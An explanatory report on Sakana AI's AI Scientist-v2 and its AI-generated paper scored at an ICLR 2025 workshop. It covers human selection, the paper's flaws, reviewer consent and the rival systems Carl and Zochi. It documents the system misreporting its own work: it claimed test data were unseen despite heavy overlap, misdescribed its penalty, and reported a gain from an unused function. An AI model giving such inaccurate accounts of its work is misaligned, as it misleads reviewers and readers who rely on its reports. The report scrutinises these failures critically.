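# Sakana AI's AI-generated paper and the ICLR 2025 workshop review

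## What Sakana AI did, and how much of the work was the AI's

The AI Scientist-v2 is a system that does machine learning research with little human help. It chains together several large language models (programs that generate text and computer code) to propose a research idea, run the experiments and write the paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford. The system is best known for a claim Sakana AI made in March 2025, in an announcement titled *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. The company said that one of the system's papers had passed peer review at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and that this was, to its knowledge, the first fully AI-generated paper to do so. The significance of this result depends on how much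 people contributed and what kind of review the paper went through.

### Conferences, workshops and blind review

In computer science, the leading conferences fill much of the role that journals have in most other sciences. Researchers submit finished papers months ahead, other researchers review them, and the conference publishes the ones it accepts. The three leading conferences in machine learning are ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML.

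Several reviewers read each submission, comment on it and score it. Under double-blind review, they do not know who wrote the paper, and the authors do not learn who reviewed it. At a main conference, the authors can usually respond to the reviewers and improve the paper before the decision. A more senior researcher or an organiser then weighs the reviews in a meta-review and decides whether to accept the paper, and can overrule the scores.

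Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, each with its own organisers and theme. They take shorter and more preliminary papers and have a lower bar for acceptance. Many conference papers start out as workshop papers. The workshop in question, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), collects four-page papers on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the Nature article that describes the system, gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, compared with 32% for the ICLR 2025 main conference.

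### From the first system to Nature

Sakana AI and its partners released the first AI Scientist in August 2024. A person had to write a starting program for each research area, such as code that trains a small language model on Shakespeare, and the system then altered that program one experiment after another. The second version writes its own starting code.

In February 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the new version to ICBINB, with the organisers' agreement. The workshop received 43 submissions. One of the three papers received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had arranged, and announced the result in March. A technical report by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) followed in April, along with the system's code. Nature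 received an account of both versions in July 2025 and published it on 25 March 2026.

### How the system produces a paper

A run, meaning one complete pass from idea to manuscript, begins with a topic. For ICBINB, the team gave the system the workshop's abstract and description, as Robert Lange of Sakana AI explained in TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*. A language model then drafts proposals. It is told to produce ideas "resembling exciting grant proposals" and to search Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, at least once before settling on one. The model uses the search results to revise each draft over several rounds, partly to avoid repeating published work. The output is a structured record with a title, a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and a list of risks.

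The experiments go through four stages, which Yamada and colleagues define as follows:

- Preliminary investigation: the system writes a minimal prototype. The stage ends when the code runs.
- Hyperparameter tuning: it adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The stage ends when training has stabilised and the code works on at least two datasets.
- Research agenda: it tests the actual idea, until the computing budget runs out.
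- Ablation studies: it removes or varies one component at a time to see what each contributes, again until the budget runs out.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of possible experiments. Each node is one attempt and holds a plan, the script that carries it out, any error message, the measurements, the figures and comments on them. If the script crashes, the system labels the node "buggy". If it runs, the system plots the results and gives the figures to a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text. If the model finds a missing legend or a misleading plot, the system labels the node buggy too.

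The system then extends several nodes at once. Each new child node tries to fix its parent's code if the parent is buggy, or to improve the experiment if the parent works. A language model chooses which working nodes to develop further by comparing their measurements, training behaviour and plot quality. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. Some nodes only repeat an earlier experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so that the paper can report an average and a spread.

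The system writes the paper last, after merging its plots into final figures. A language model drafts the whole manuscript in one pass, and a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, then revises it. The reasoning model is given the current page count and the page limit, the output of a syntax checker, and the vision-language model's comments on whether captions match figures and whether the appendix repeats a figure from the main text.

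### Which models wrote the workshop papers

The Nature paper and the technical report differ on the models. In the Methods section of the Nature paper, Lu and colleagues name OpenAI's o3 for ideas and for criticising code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code, GPT-4o for images and o4-mini for reviewing. In the technical report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and GPT-4o gave feedback and summarised results. (That list has no entry for the model that generated the ideas.)

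The workshop papers must have come from the older set of models. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of the Nature article with its full supplement, gives the exact model versions used in the later experiments. The Claude Sonnet 4 version is dated May 2025 and the o3 version April 2025, so neither had been released at the time of the March announcement. The supplement also lists separate search settings for the ICLR experiment and for later tests, and the ICLR settings match the technical report exactly. The Methods section of the Nature article therefore describes a later build of the system than the one whose papers the reviewers read.

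For the workshop papers, the search could use up to 57 nodes, 21 in the first stage and 12 in each of the other three, and each node could run for at most an hour. Repair took priority over refinement, with the probability of working on a buggy node set to 1.0, compared with 0.2 in the later tests. The team capped a whole run at 15 hours, so a run that used all 57 nodes had to execute many of them in parallel or finish them well within the hour.

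In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, the professor who led the project at the University of British Columbia, put the cost of a paper at around $140. The first AI Scientist, which used ready-made templates, had cost roughly $10 to $15 a paper.

### What people chose

In the March announcement, Sakana AI wrote that its people "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers. A year later, when the Nature paper came out, Sakana AI again described the submissions as "unedited, fully AI-generated papers". The longer documents describe much more human involvement than "merely" suggests.

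According to the technical report, the system first generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, all on core machine learning. The team then changed the prompt to ask for applications in fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. People chose three of these roughly forty ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second. They ran the whole pipeline several times on each idea, with a new random seed each time, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues do not say in that account how many runs they did.

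The supplement does have counts. People kept one idea, one experiment and one write-up for each submission, out of these totals:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compositional regularization (scored above the threshold) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise and calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

These numbers don't fit the earlier account well. Twenty-five core ideas is close enough to "around twenty", but 136 applied ideas is not. According to the technical report, each run yielded one manuscript, but eight attempts led to 24 write-ups for the successful paper, so the system must have written up at least one experiment more than once. For the pest paper, at least ten of the 16 attempts never reached a write-up. Neither document explains the differences. The supplement is later and more detailed, so its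 numbers are probably more reliable. If so, people filtered much more heavily than the technical report implied.

Counting every attempt also raises the price. If $140 covers one full pass, the eight attempts behind the successful paper would have cost about $1,100, and the 30 attempts behind all three submissions about $4,200. These estimates are rough, since a failed attempt may cost less and extra write-ups add to the total, but getting one paper past the reviewers probably cost several times Clune's figure.

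The stated selection criteria also changed between accounts. According to the announcement, the team chose its top three for "diversity and quality". According to the technical report, it chose ideas for workshop fit and potential interest, and manuscripts for coherence and scientific quality. In Nature, Lu and colleagues list three criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was correct. According to the supplement, people also considered whether current language models could realistically carry out an idea, dropped experiments whose design did not reflect the hypothesis, and discarded drafts with missing citations, broken figures or the wrong length.

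The difference matters because a script could do most of the checking for page limits and broken citations, but picking a manuscript for its scientific quality is close to what a reviewer does. A person who does it well is predicting the reviewers' verdict. Even according to the Nature version, someone had to read code and judge whether it tested the stated hypothesis, which takes training. The author contributions statement credits three of the researchers with validating many generated papers and checking their code.

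People also shaped the inputs. For the applied paper, they picked several datasets, including pest photographs and chest X-rays, from Kaggle, a website that hosts data for machine learning competitions. From 136 ideas, they then chose one that suited the pest data. These choices affected only the pest paper, which did not pass. The writing instructions affected more than that paper. Lange tailored the pipeline to the workshop, and the prompt for ICBINB manuscripts described negative, unexpected or inconclusive findings as valid contributions there. A human author would learn this from the call for papers, but here a person built it into the system.

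### Whose success was it?

Yamada and colleagues argue in the technical report that choosing among finished outputs does not change their content. Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of the submitted papers, and each run was automated from start to finish. The team calls the human part "meta-selection" and compares it to a professor deciding which of many students' work is ready to submit. They add that they could have skipped the final choice by sending every manuscript to peer review, but did not want to. Lu and colleagues make the related point that without the filtering, the same papers would still have existed in the same form, but among others and at a greater total cost.

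This is accurate about who wrote the text, and it sets The AI Scientist-v2 apart from rival systems of the same months. People wrote the related-work section and edited other parts of the papers by Carl, the Autoscience Institute's system. For Zochi, Intology's system, people steered the experiments and made the figures. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) therefore classes The AI Scientist-v2 as fully automated in ideas, experiments and writing, and Carl and Zochi as semi-automated.

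The contrast is less sharp for the ICBINB papers. Luo and colleagues note that human experts must approve the work of Carl and Zochi at three checkpoints: after the idea, after the experiments, and after the write-up. Sakana AI's team filtered at the same three points, but only kept or dropped outputs, while the people behind Carl and Zochi also made changes. That difference matters somewhat, but "fully automated" describes what Sakana AI's software can do unattended, not how the team used it for the workshop.

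Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch within days of the announcement that the results were "a bit misleading". People on the team had picked the outputs they thought might be accepted. Guzdial thought this showed that people and AI can be effective together, not that AI alone can produce scientific progress.

The comparison with a professor supports Guzdial's view more than the authors'. A professor who sets the theme, checks the code and decides which of 24 drafts to submit would normally sign the paper, and few colleagues would credit its acceptance entirely to the student. Still, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. The machine did produce the paper's contents, as the authors say, but the paper's success also depended on someone who knew which draft to submit, as Guzdial says.

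### How much selection can do

A little arithmetic shows how much that knowledge could be worth. Suppose that a share *q* of runs would produce a paper that passes review, that the runs are independent, and that people can always spot a passing paper if there is one. One run fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* runs all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of having at least one paper that passes is then

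1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* = 0.1, a single run passes one time in ten. That guess is not far-fetched. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), on a different system, describes about ten ideas for each success, though success there meant beating an existing method, and human reviewers rejected some of the ideas. With a perfect judge choosing among ten runs, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The same system would have a 57% chance with eight runs, the number of experiment attempts behind the successful paper, and a 92% chance with 24, the number of write-ups.

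The same formula can be solved for *q*. For an even chance of at least one success, *q* has to be 50% with a single run, about 8% with eight runs, and just under 3% with 24. The technical report doesn't give *n*, which is a serious gap because readers can't tell from the report alone whether the system writes a passable workshop paper half the time or one time in 35. The researchers did not claim to know the success rate and left it to future work. They said they wanted to see whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review.

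In practice, selection raises the chance by less than the formula allows. If people picked at random, *n* would make no difference and the chance would stay at *q*. The team's judgement was somewhere between random choice and the formula's upper limit, and two of its three choices failed. The write-ups were also not independent. If people settled on one experiment first, as the order of the filter suggests, then all 24 drafts of the successful paper reported the same results, and good or bad results would have affected every draft.

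Knowing *n* is not enough to work out *q*, because the team sent only three of the 37 write-ups in the supplement to reviewers. One scored above the threshold and two scored below it, so the share of the 37 that would have passed could be anywhere between 1 in 37 and 35 in 37. It is probably towards the lower end, because the team sent what it considered its best work and only one of the three papers got through. If its judgement was any good, the rest would have done worse.

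Having a program choose the papers would answer much of Guzdial's objection, and the team's Automated Reviewer, a language-model system that scores papers and predicts acceptance, is a candidate. With its default instructions, written for a top conference, it rated all three submissions below the acceptance threshold. Yamada and colleagues write in the supplement that after the team recalibrated it for a workshop, it rated one above the threshold, the same paper the human reviewers favoured. Three papers are far too few to show that it could have found that paper among the 37 write-ups, and the team itself chose the ICBINB submissions.

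## What passing peer review meant

"Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization" was the paper that scored above the threshold. It is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who knows the digits and can multiply can work out 7 × 4 without having seen that problem before. Neural networks often do this poorly, and the system's hypothesis was that an extra penalty during training would help.

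### The experiment in the successful paper

The network takes a short arithmetic expression, such as "3+4", and outputs a number. It first converts each character into an embedding, a list of numbers it learns for that character. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network built for sequences, then processes the embeddings one at a time and updates its hidden state, a running summary of the expression so far. A last layer turns the final hidden state into an answer.

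Training adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error. The system added a penalty on the differences between successive embeddings:

total loss = prediction error + *λ* × average of ‖*e*ₜ₊₁ − *e*ₜ‖²

Here *e*ₜ is the embedding of the *t*-th character, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty was meant to reduce changes in the embedding from one character to the next, and so push the network to build up an expression's meaning from its parts.

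Raising the penalty's weight, *λ*, brought successive embeddings closer together, as intended, but did not improve test accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Without the penalty, a network trained on 1,000 random expressions got about 84% of the 200 test expressions right, counting any answer within 0.5 of the true one as correct. A wider range of operators made the task harder, with or without the penalty.

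The original proposal, which Yamada and colleagues reprint in the technical report, was more ambitious. It outlined experiments on SCAN and COGS, two benchmarks for compositional generalization, followed by machine translation and other language tasks. The finished paper includes only the arithmetic experiments.

### The two rejected papers

The label noise paper examined how wrong labels on some training images affect a classifier, particularly whether they make it overconfident. One reviewer called the paper unfinished and pointed to question marks where citations should have been. The same reviewer could not tell how temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, had affected the results. The team found the reason when it inspected the code. The system had written a temperature scaling function but never used it, although the manuscript reports a marginal improvement from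 it.

The pest paper tested how well an image classifier recognises crop pests and diseases when the pictures are blurred, shifted or changed in brightness. One reviewer recommended acceptance, while another objected that the paper drew conclusions about real farms without testing anything on one.

The team also reviewed all three papers itself and scored each out of 10, once as a workshop paper and once as a conference paper:

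| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Mean | Team's workshop score | Team's conference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Label noise and calibration | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |

The pest paper's scores show how noisy this kind of review can be. One reviewer gave it a 7, the highest score any of the three papers received, and another gave it a 3, which the review form labels a "clear rejection". With only two or three reviewers per paper, the result depends a lot on who they are.

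### What the scores meant

On the workshop's review form, a 7 means "good paper, accept" and a 6 means "marginally above acceptance threshold". The successful paper therefore had one clear recommendation and two marginal ones. Its average score put it in about the top 45% of submissions, or roughly 19th out of 43. At a 70% acceptance rate, the workshop would have accepted about 30 papers, so this one was comfortably among them. *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review* (Buntz, 2025) gives the threshold as 6, while Sakana AI refers only to an "average acceptance threshold" without giving a number.

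Reviewers also rated their own confidence, with 5 meaning absolute certainty. Two of the three allowed the team to publish their reviews, and the third did not reply. The reviewer who gave the 7 reported a confidence of 4, meaning confident but not certain. The other published review had a score of 6 and a confidence of 2, which on the form means that the reviewer stands by the verdict but may well have misunderstood key points. One of that review's two paragraphs summarises the work.

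Yamada and colleagues write in their summary of the reviews that all the reviewers asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should help. The only request in the shorter review, as published, is for experiments on other tasks. At least one of the three reviews was therefore less thorough than the summary suggests.

### A decision nobody made

The organisers skipped the meta-review for the AI-generated paper because they knew the team would withdraw it. Sakana AI said so in its March announcement and added that the organisers could "in theory" have rejected the paper. A footnote defines "passing" as receiving an average score above the average acceptance threshold.

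The technical report, published a month later, is more definite, stating that the paper "would have been accepted after meta-review were it human-generated" (Yamada and colleagues). The Nature version, by Lu and colleagues, falls between the two, reporting that the organisers said the paper would "in all likelihood" have been accepted.

The Nature wording is probably the fairest. It is a prediction by the people who would have made the decision, and the paper's rank supports it. A paper with three positive reviews in the top half of a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions would rarely be rejected at the last step. But both documents elsewhere present this prediction as fact. A table in the technical report lists the paper as "Accepted", and a figure caption in Nature describes it as "accepted via peer review". The Nature abstract is worded more carefully and refers to "the first round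 of peer review".

The paper cleared the reviewers' scoring, but no one with the power to accept or reject it ever made that decision. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute where Clune is a faculty member, leaves out this qualification when it describes the paper as "clearing formal academic scrutiny" in *The AI Scientist* (2026).

### How high was the bar?

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. These rates understate the difference in standard, because submissions to the main conference are also generally more complete. The workshop had no exchange between authors and reviewers, so the system never had to respond to criticism of its paper.

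The team did not think any of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. It gave the successful paper a 4 ("borderline reject") by main-conference standards and a 5 ("borderline accept") by workshop standards. Sakana AI wrote in its March announcement that the papers it had sent "may qualify" for the workshop track, but in the technical report the team gave the other two 3 out of 10 by workshop standards, which is a rejection. Clune later told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great".

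Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in the same article that a "mediocre graduate student" would certainly get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions.

Suppose an average author submits three papers, each with an independent 70% chance of acceptance. At least one would be accepted 97% of the time, and the chance of getting one acceptance or none, and so doing no better than the system, is only 22%. A mediocre student would presumably have a lower chance per paper. At 50%, the student would still get at least one paper accepted 88% of the time, and would get one or none half the time. Even at 30%, the chance of at least one acceptance is 66%.

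So "at least one of three" was a lenient test, and the system's result looks somewhat below average for this workshop. Three attempts are too few to place it much more precisely, since one success in three is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. That rate would also apply only to papers people had selected from the system's output. Schneider's comparison is less dismissive than it sounds, because it came with an estimate that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

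### What the reviewers missed

After the review, the team went through the successful paper and its code and found a series of errors, the most serious of which concerns the test data. The manuscript describes the 200 test expressions as "not seen during training", which is essential for an experiment on new combinations. But the code that Yamada and colleagues reproduce does nothing to keep test expressions out of the training set. The code picks two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random, so there are only 81 possible expressions per operator. The team generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication and reported that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

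The true overlap is probably much higher than 57%. Two operators allow 162 expressions. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss any particular one is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so the training set would contain practically every expression that could appear in the test. The team seems to have arrived at 57% by counting each shared expression once but dividing by all 200 test items, including repeats. Because of repeats, 200 random draws from 162 expressions contain only about 115 distinct ones, and 115 is 57.5% of 200. Using all four operators would not have helped much, since about 95% of the test items would still have appeared in training.

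This undermines the paper's main finding. The experiment could not show whether the penalty helps with unseen combinations, because the test contained almost none. It mostly measured how well the network had learned expressions in its training data. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap could significantly affect the reliability of the results, but still call the paper "technically sound". That is hard to accept even if the overlap was 57%, as they report, and harder if it was nearly total.

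The description of the penalty is also wrong. The system wrote in the manuscript that it penalised changes in the hidden state, but the code penalises changes between the embeddings of neighbouring characters. The hidden state reflects everything the network has read so far, while a character's embedding is the same wherever the character appears. In an expression like "3+4", neighbours are always a digit and an operator, so the penalty pulls the embeddings of digits and operators towards each other, which if anything makes the characters harder to tell apart.

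The team warned that readers could be misled on this point, and one reviewer was. The more confident of the two published reviews describes the penalty as acting on "the hidden state" and praises the idea of "squeezing" it. The reviewer reasonably believed the manuscript, and so gave a 7 to a method that the system had not tested.

Other mistakes were visible in the paper itself. The system credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published it in 1997. This error was embarrassing, as Sakana AI admitted, but it did not affect the results. One figure caption describes falling accuracy where the plot shows rising error. In the appendix, the system compared its network with a version that uses attention, a mechanism for weighing different parts of the input, and concluded that the two performed about equally well. Its own figure shows the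 attention version at 100%, far above the basic network. In its guidelines, ICBINB told reviewers they did not have to read appendices, so they may not have seen that figure.

Buntz's article credits the reviewers with spotting the imprecise description of the penalty and the contradiction about attention. The remarks it cites are not in either published review, but they match notes that Sakana AI's researchers wrote in the margins of the paper.

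The positive scores are weak evidence that the AI-generated paper's findings were correct. The workshop asked reviewers to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, not to rerun the code, and the manuscript contained false information about the test set, so the scores don't show that the reviewers were unusually careless. Nobody audited the code behind the 40 other submissions, so there is no way to tell whether the AI-generated paper contained more errors than the human-written ones.

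### Are negative results an easier target?

Sakana AI responded in a footnote to its announcement to the expected complaint that ICBINB's theme made the task easier. It said it had chosen the workshop for its broad scope, whereas most workshops focus on a single topic. It also argued that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes, and that negative results are especially valuable when they expose wider limitations of deep learning. The workshop's organisers hold a similar view, writing on its home page that there is more to machine learning research than "tables with bold numbers", in which bold usually marks the best score.

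Negative results can be worth publishing, which is a good defence of the workshop, but they are still easier to produce than positive ones. Most new ideas in machine learning don't improve on existing methods, so a system that tries many of them will collect failures quickly. Mistakes are also harder to notice in a negative result, because a bug that stops a method from working looks the same as a method that doesn't work. A reviewer who expects a negative result has little reason to suspect a bug. A venue that wanted improvements would have rejected the paper for the same result.

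A good negative result is in some ways harder than a positive one, because the author has to show that the experiment would have detected an effect if there had been one, and then explain the failure. ICBINB's call for papers lists four features of a submission: a real-world use case, a deep learning solution from the literature, a negative or unexpected outcome, and an analysis of why the approach failed. The successful paper had the negative outcome and some brief speculation about causes. It had no real-world use case, and it tested a method the system had invented. One reviewer nevertheless wrote that it fitted the workshop's scope.

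But fitting the theme was not enough to get a paper through review. The pest paper was also about failure and dealt with a practical application, as the call requested. The team thought it suited the workshop "especially well", but two of its three reviewers recommended rejection.

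## Disclosure and the reviewers' consent

The reviewers who scored the three papers were also subjects in a study of how reviewers judge AI-generated research. Such a study needs permission from the venue, approval from an ethics committee and some arrangement with its subjects. Sakana AI and its partners documented the first two well. It is less clear what the reviewers knew and whether they agreed to take part.

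### Permission and ethics approval

Sakana AI said in its announcement that it had the full cooperation of ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. The organisers confirmed this in their guidelines for reviewers, where they mention approval from "the central ICLR workshop chairs". The company and the organisers agreed on three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers.

The organisers could have refused. Ashwinee Panda, a University of Maryland researcher who was organising a different ICLR workshop, wrote on X that Sakana AI had proposed the experiment to that workshop too and that its organisers had turned it down.

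The University of British Columbia's Behavioral Research Ethics Board approved the study under protocol number H24-02652. The board is an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves research on human subjects, and the protocol treated the reviewers as human participants. According to the ethics statement by Lu and colleagues in Nature, the team had to tell reviewers that a small number of submissions were AI-generated, though not which ones, and reviewers could opt out of handling any paper that might be AI-generated.

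The statement does not say that the reviewers consented. In the article, Lu and colleagues mention only the organisers' consent. Canada's national policy on research ethics allows a board to relax the usual consent rules when the risk to participants is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. The board may therefore have counted the opt-out as consent or let the study go ahead without consent, and the published statement is consistent with both.

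### What reviewers knew, and when

The notice was a short paragraph in ICBINB's reviewer guidelines, below the criteria for judging papers. The organisers wrote that they had included 3 AI-generated papers among 43 submissions as "a small experiment", and that a reviewer might get one, though this was unlikely. Anyone who preferred not to review such papers could email the workshop by 11 February 2025, and the organisers would reassign papers. Reviews were due on 28 February.

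"Unlikely" was a fair description for a reviewer assigned one paper, who had a 7% chance of getting an AI-generated one. For a reviewer randomly assigned three papers, the chance was about 20%. The three AI-generated submissions received eight reviews in total, so at most eight people reviewed one.

The organisers did not name Sakana AI, mention a university study or explain that the scores would be the study's results. They also did not say that the papers would be withdrawn whatever their scores. A reviewer willing to help with an experiment on AI writing, but not with a company's product test, could not have known there was a reason to object.

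In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues give two accounts of when reviewers were informed. They write in one step of their method, and again in a paragraph on ethics, that reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated. Two steps later in the method, they write that reviewers "were informed of the experiment only after peer review".

Taken literally, the later sentence is wrong, because the organisers used the word "experiment" in a notice with a deadline before the reviews were due. It most likely means that reviewers knew beforehand that there was an experiment, and learned afterwards who was running it and which papers were involved. Researchers often debrief participants this way when they have to withhold something from them. The sentence could also be left over from an earlier plan or draft. Lu and colleagues do not repeat it in Nature, where they mention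 only the advance notice.

### Was an opt-out enough?

Informed consent normally means people understand what a study involves and agree to take part. The ICBINB reviewers received some of the relevant information, and the organisers treated their silence as agreement.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. If reviewers had known which papers were AI-generated, their scores would have partly measured their attitudes to AI, so the team had to conceal which ones were. The burden on reviewers was also small. At most eight people did one extra review of a four-page paper, which was the work they had volunteered for, and they could opt out by email. The organisers also gave the exact number of AI-generated papers, which is more disclosure than the technical report's "some submissions might be AI-generated" suggests.

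A reviewer who skimmed the guidelines and missed the paragraph was treated as having consented. Reviewers are unpaid and give their time on the understanding that it helps other researchers and the field. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, complained on X in March 2025 that AI-scientist projects were using peer review as a free evaluation service without reviewers' consent.

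The need for blinding justifies hiding which papers were AI-generated, but it does not require an opt-out rather than an opt-in. The organisers could have asked every reviewer to tick a box agreeing to review papers that might be AI-generated, and those who agreed would still not have known which ones they had. Fewer people might have signed up, and those who did might have been unusually friendly to AI. But an opt-out has a milder form of the same problem, because the most hostile reviewers can leave.

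The reviewers were notified and could opt out, but most of them probably did not give informed consent in the usual sense. That is defensible for a study with so little risk. The burden on reviewers was small because there were only three papers, so the practice would be harder to defend if many companies did the same thing.

Yamada and colleagues treated reviewers' silence as consent to take part in the study, but they published reviews only with permission. They printed two of the successful paper's three reviews. The third reviewer never replied, so they left out the text of that review but reported its score and included it in their summary of what reviewers thought.

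### The withdrawal

Before submitting anything, the team agreed with ICLR and the workshop to withdraw the AI-generated papers after review. According to Lu and colleagues, this applied to all three papers regardless of the outcome. They reasoned that publication would set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating fully automated work.

The arrangement also kept the papers off the public forum of OpenReview, the website ICLR uses to handle submissions and reviews. Sakana AI instead posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, along with its own reviews, and invited readers to judge them.

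The withdrawal protected the other authors at the workshop, because no AI-generated paper took a place from a human-written one. It did less to avoid setting a precedent. The successful paper never entered the workshop's record, but Lu and colleagues reprinted it in full in the supplement to their Nature article, clearly identified as AI-generated. Sakana AI also got most of the benefit of an acceptance, since it could announce that the paper had passed peer review.

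### Label first, or judge first?

Yamada and colleagues write that all AI-generated papers should be clearly labeled wherever they appear in public. They are less sure about labels during review. Sakana AI also raised this issue in its announcement, suggesting that it might be better to judge the science on its merits first, to avoid bias against it.

A reviewer who is biased against AI-generated papers could mark down a good one, and authors who expect this have a reason to hide their use of AI. Labeling each paper would also spoil a comparison between AI-generated and human work.

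But a label also helps reviewers see where to look for mistakes. Human authors usually know what their own code does, so reviewers rarely check whether it matches the method described in the paper. In the successful paper, the code did not match the description, and one reviewer praised a penalty on the hidden state that the system had never tested. A reviewer who knew that a language model had written both the code and the description would have had good reason to ask for the code.

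Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) that journals and conferences audit the generated code and the logs of the research process. They can only do that if they know which papers are AI-generated.

The ICBINB notice was a compromise that in effect labelled the whole pool of submissions rather than individual papers. That suits a single experiment, but as a general practice it would put all authors under the same suspicion, and reviewers would learn nothing about the particular paper they were reviewing. For ordinary submissions, the case for labelling before review seems stronger. Researchers who need blinding for an experiment can ask for an exemption, as Sakana AI's team did.

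### Carl and Zochi

Two other companies had AI-generated papers accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops. On 3 March, before Sakana AI's announcement, AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) reported that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted work by Autoscience's system, Carl. The workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions in total. Intology's system, Zochi, had two papers accepted. A forum thread titled *AI-authored papers* identifies them as CS-ReFT, a method for adapting language models efficiently, and Siege, a method for bypassing their safety training.

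An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that month that Autoscience and Intology, unlike Sakana AI, had not informed the conference's leaders in advance. According to Undark, the people who reviewed Carl's papers did not know that they came from an AI system. Panda objected that submitting such papers without asking took away the organisers' right to refuse them and disrespected reviewers' time.

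| | The AI Scientist-v2 | Carl | Zochi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human work on the papers | Chose among outputs, edited nothing | Wrote related work, polished language, fixed citations and formatting | Gave feedback, made figures, edited the text |
| ICLR leadership told | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewers told | Yes, by a general notice | No | Presumably not |
| Outcome | One of three above the threshold, withdrawn before a decision | Three of four accepted | Two accepted |

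In an interview for Buntz's *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...* (2025), Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, argued that peer review builds credibility for automated researchers just as it does for human ones, and that the papers contribute to the scientific community. This explains why a company would want its papers reviewed, but not why it couldn't tell the organisers. Cowan also told Undark that one of the standards built into Carl is not to use human subjects. That rule covers the experiments Carl runs, but the reviewers were, in effect, the subjects of an experiment that Autoscience ran.

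The companies also disagree about who was first. In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI wrote that an unnamed group, evidently Autoscience, had submitted only "partially AI-generated" papers to a track with lower requirements. It added that the reviewers of those papers had on average recommended rejection, but that the track, which aims to be inclusive, had accepted the papers anyway.

Buntz reports that Autoscience replied in April that Carl had a higher acceptance rate, that its papers had gone through meta-review, and that it had submitted to standard workshops, not to a niche venue for negative results. By then a workshop had also accepted a full-length paper by Carl on using a language model's early internal signals to predict whether it will refuse a request. The company said people had made only minor edits to that paper's citations and formatting.

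The acceptance rates are weak evidence for comparing the two companies' systems. If the four successes had been distributed at random among the seven papers, Carl would have had at least three of them 37% of the time. The venues also differed, and Sakana AI's one success was a review score rather than an acceptance.

The point about meta-review is stronger, but it leaves the company that disclosed more with the weaker claim to an acceptance. The organisers knew about the planned withdrawal of Sakana AI's paper, so they never made a decision on it. Carl's papers got decisions from a conference that had not been asked for consent.

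Autoscience has the better claim to the first acceptance of research done largely by AI, and Sakana AI to the first paper without any human editing to score above a workshop's threshold. Neither is the first fully AI-generated paper that a venue knowingly accepted. Intology later claimed a different first, at the main conference of ACL, the leading venue for research on language processing. In its announcement, reposted on LessWrong as *Zochi publishes a paper*, it called this a "significantly higher bar" than the workshops.

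### The rules that followed

The ICBINB guidelines that contained the notice also stated that language models "are not eligible for authorship" and that people are responsible for whatever appears under their names. This followed the existing rule of the main ICLR 2025 conference.

For 2026, the programme chairs added a requirement that authors describe how they used language models, both in the paper and in the submission form. Even if a model produced an entire piece of research, the chairs wrote, "we still require a human author for accountability". A substantial falsehood written by a model would count as the authors' own violation of the code of ethics. Under that rule, a human author would have had to answer for the successful paper's false statement that its test expressions were "not seen during training".

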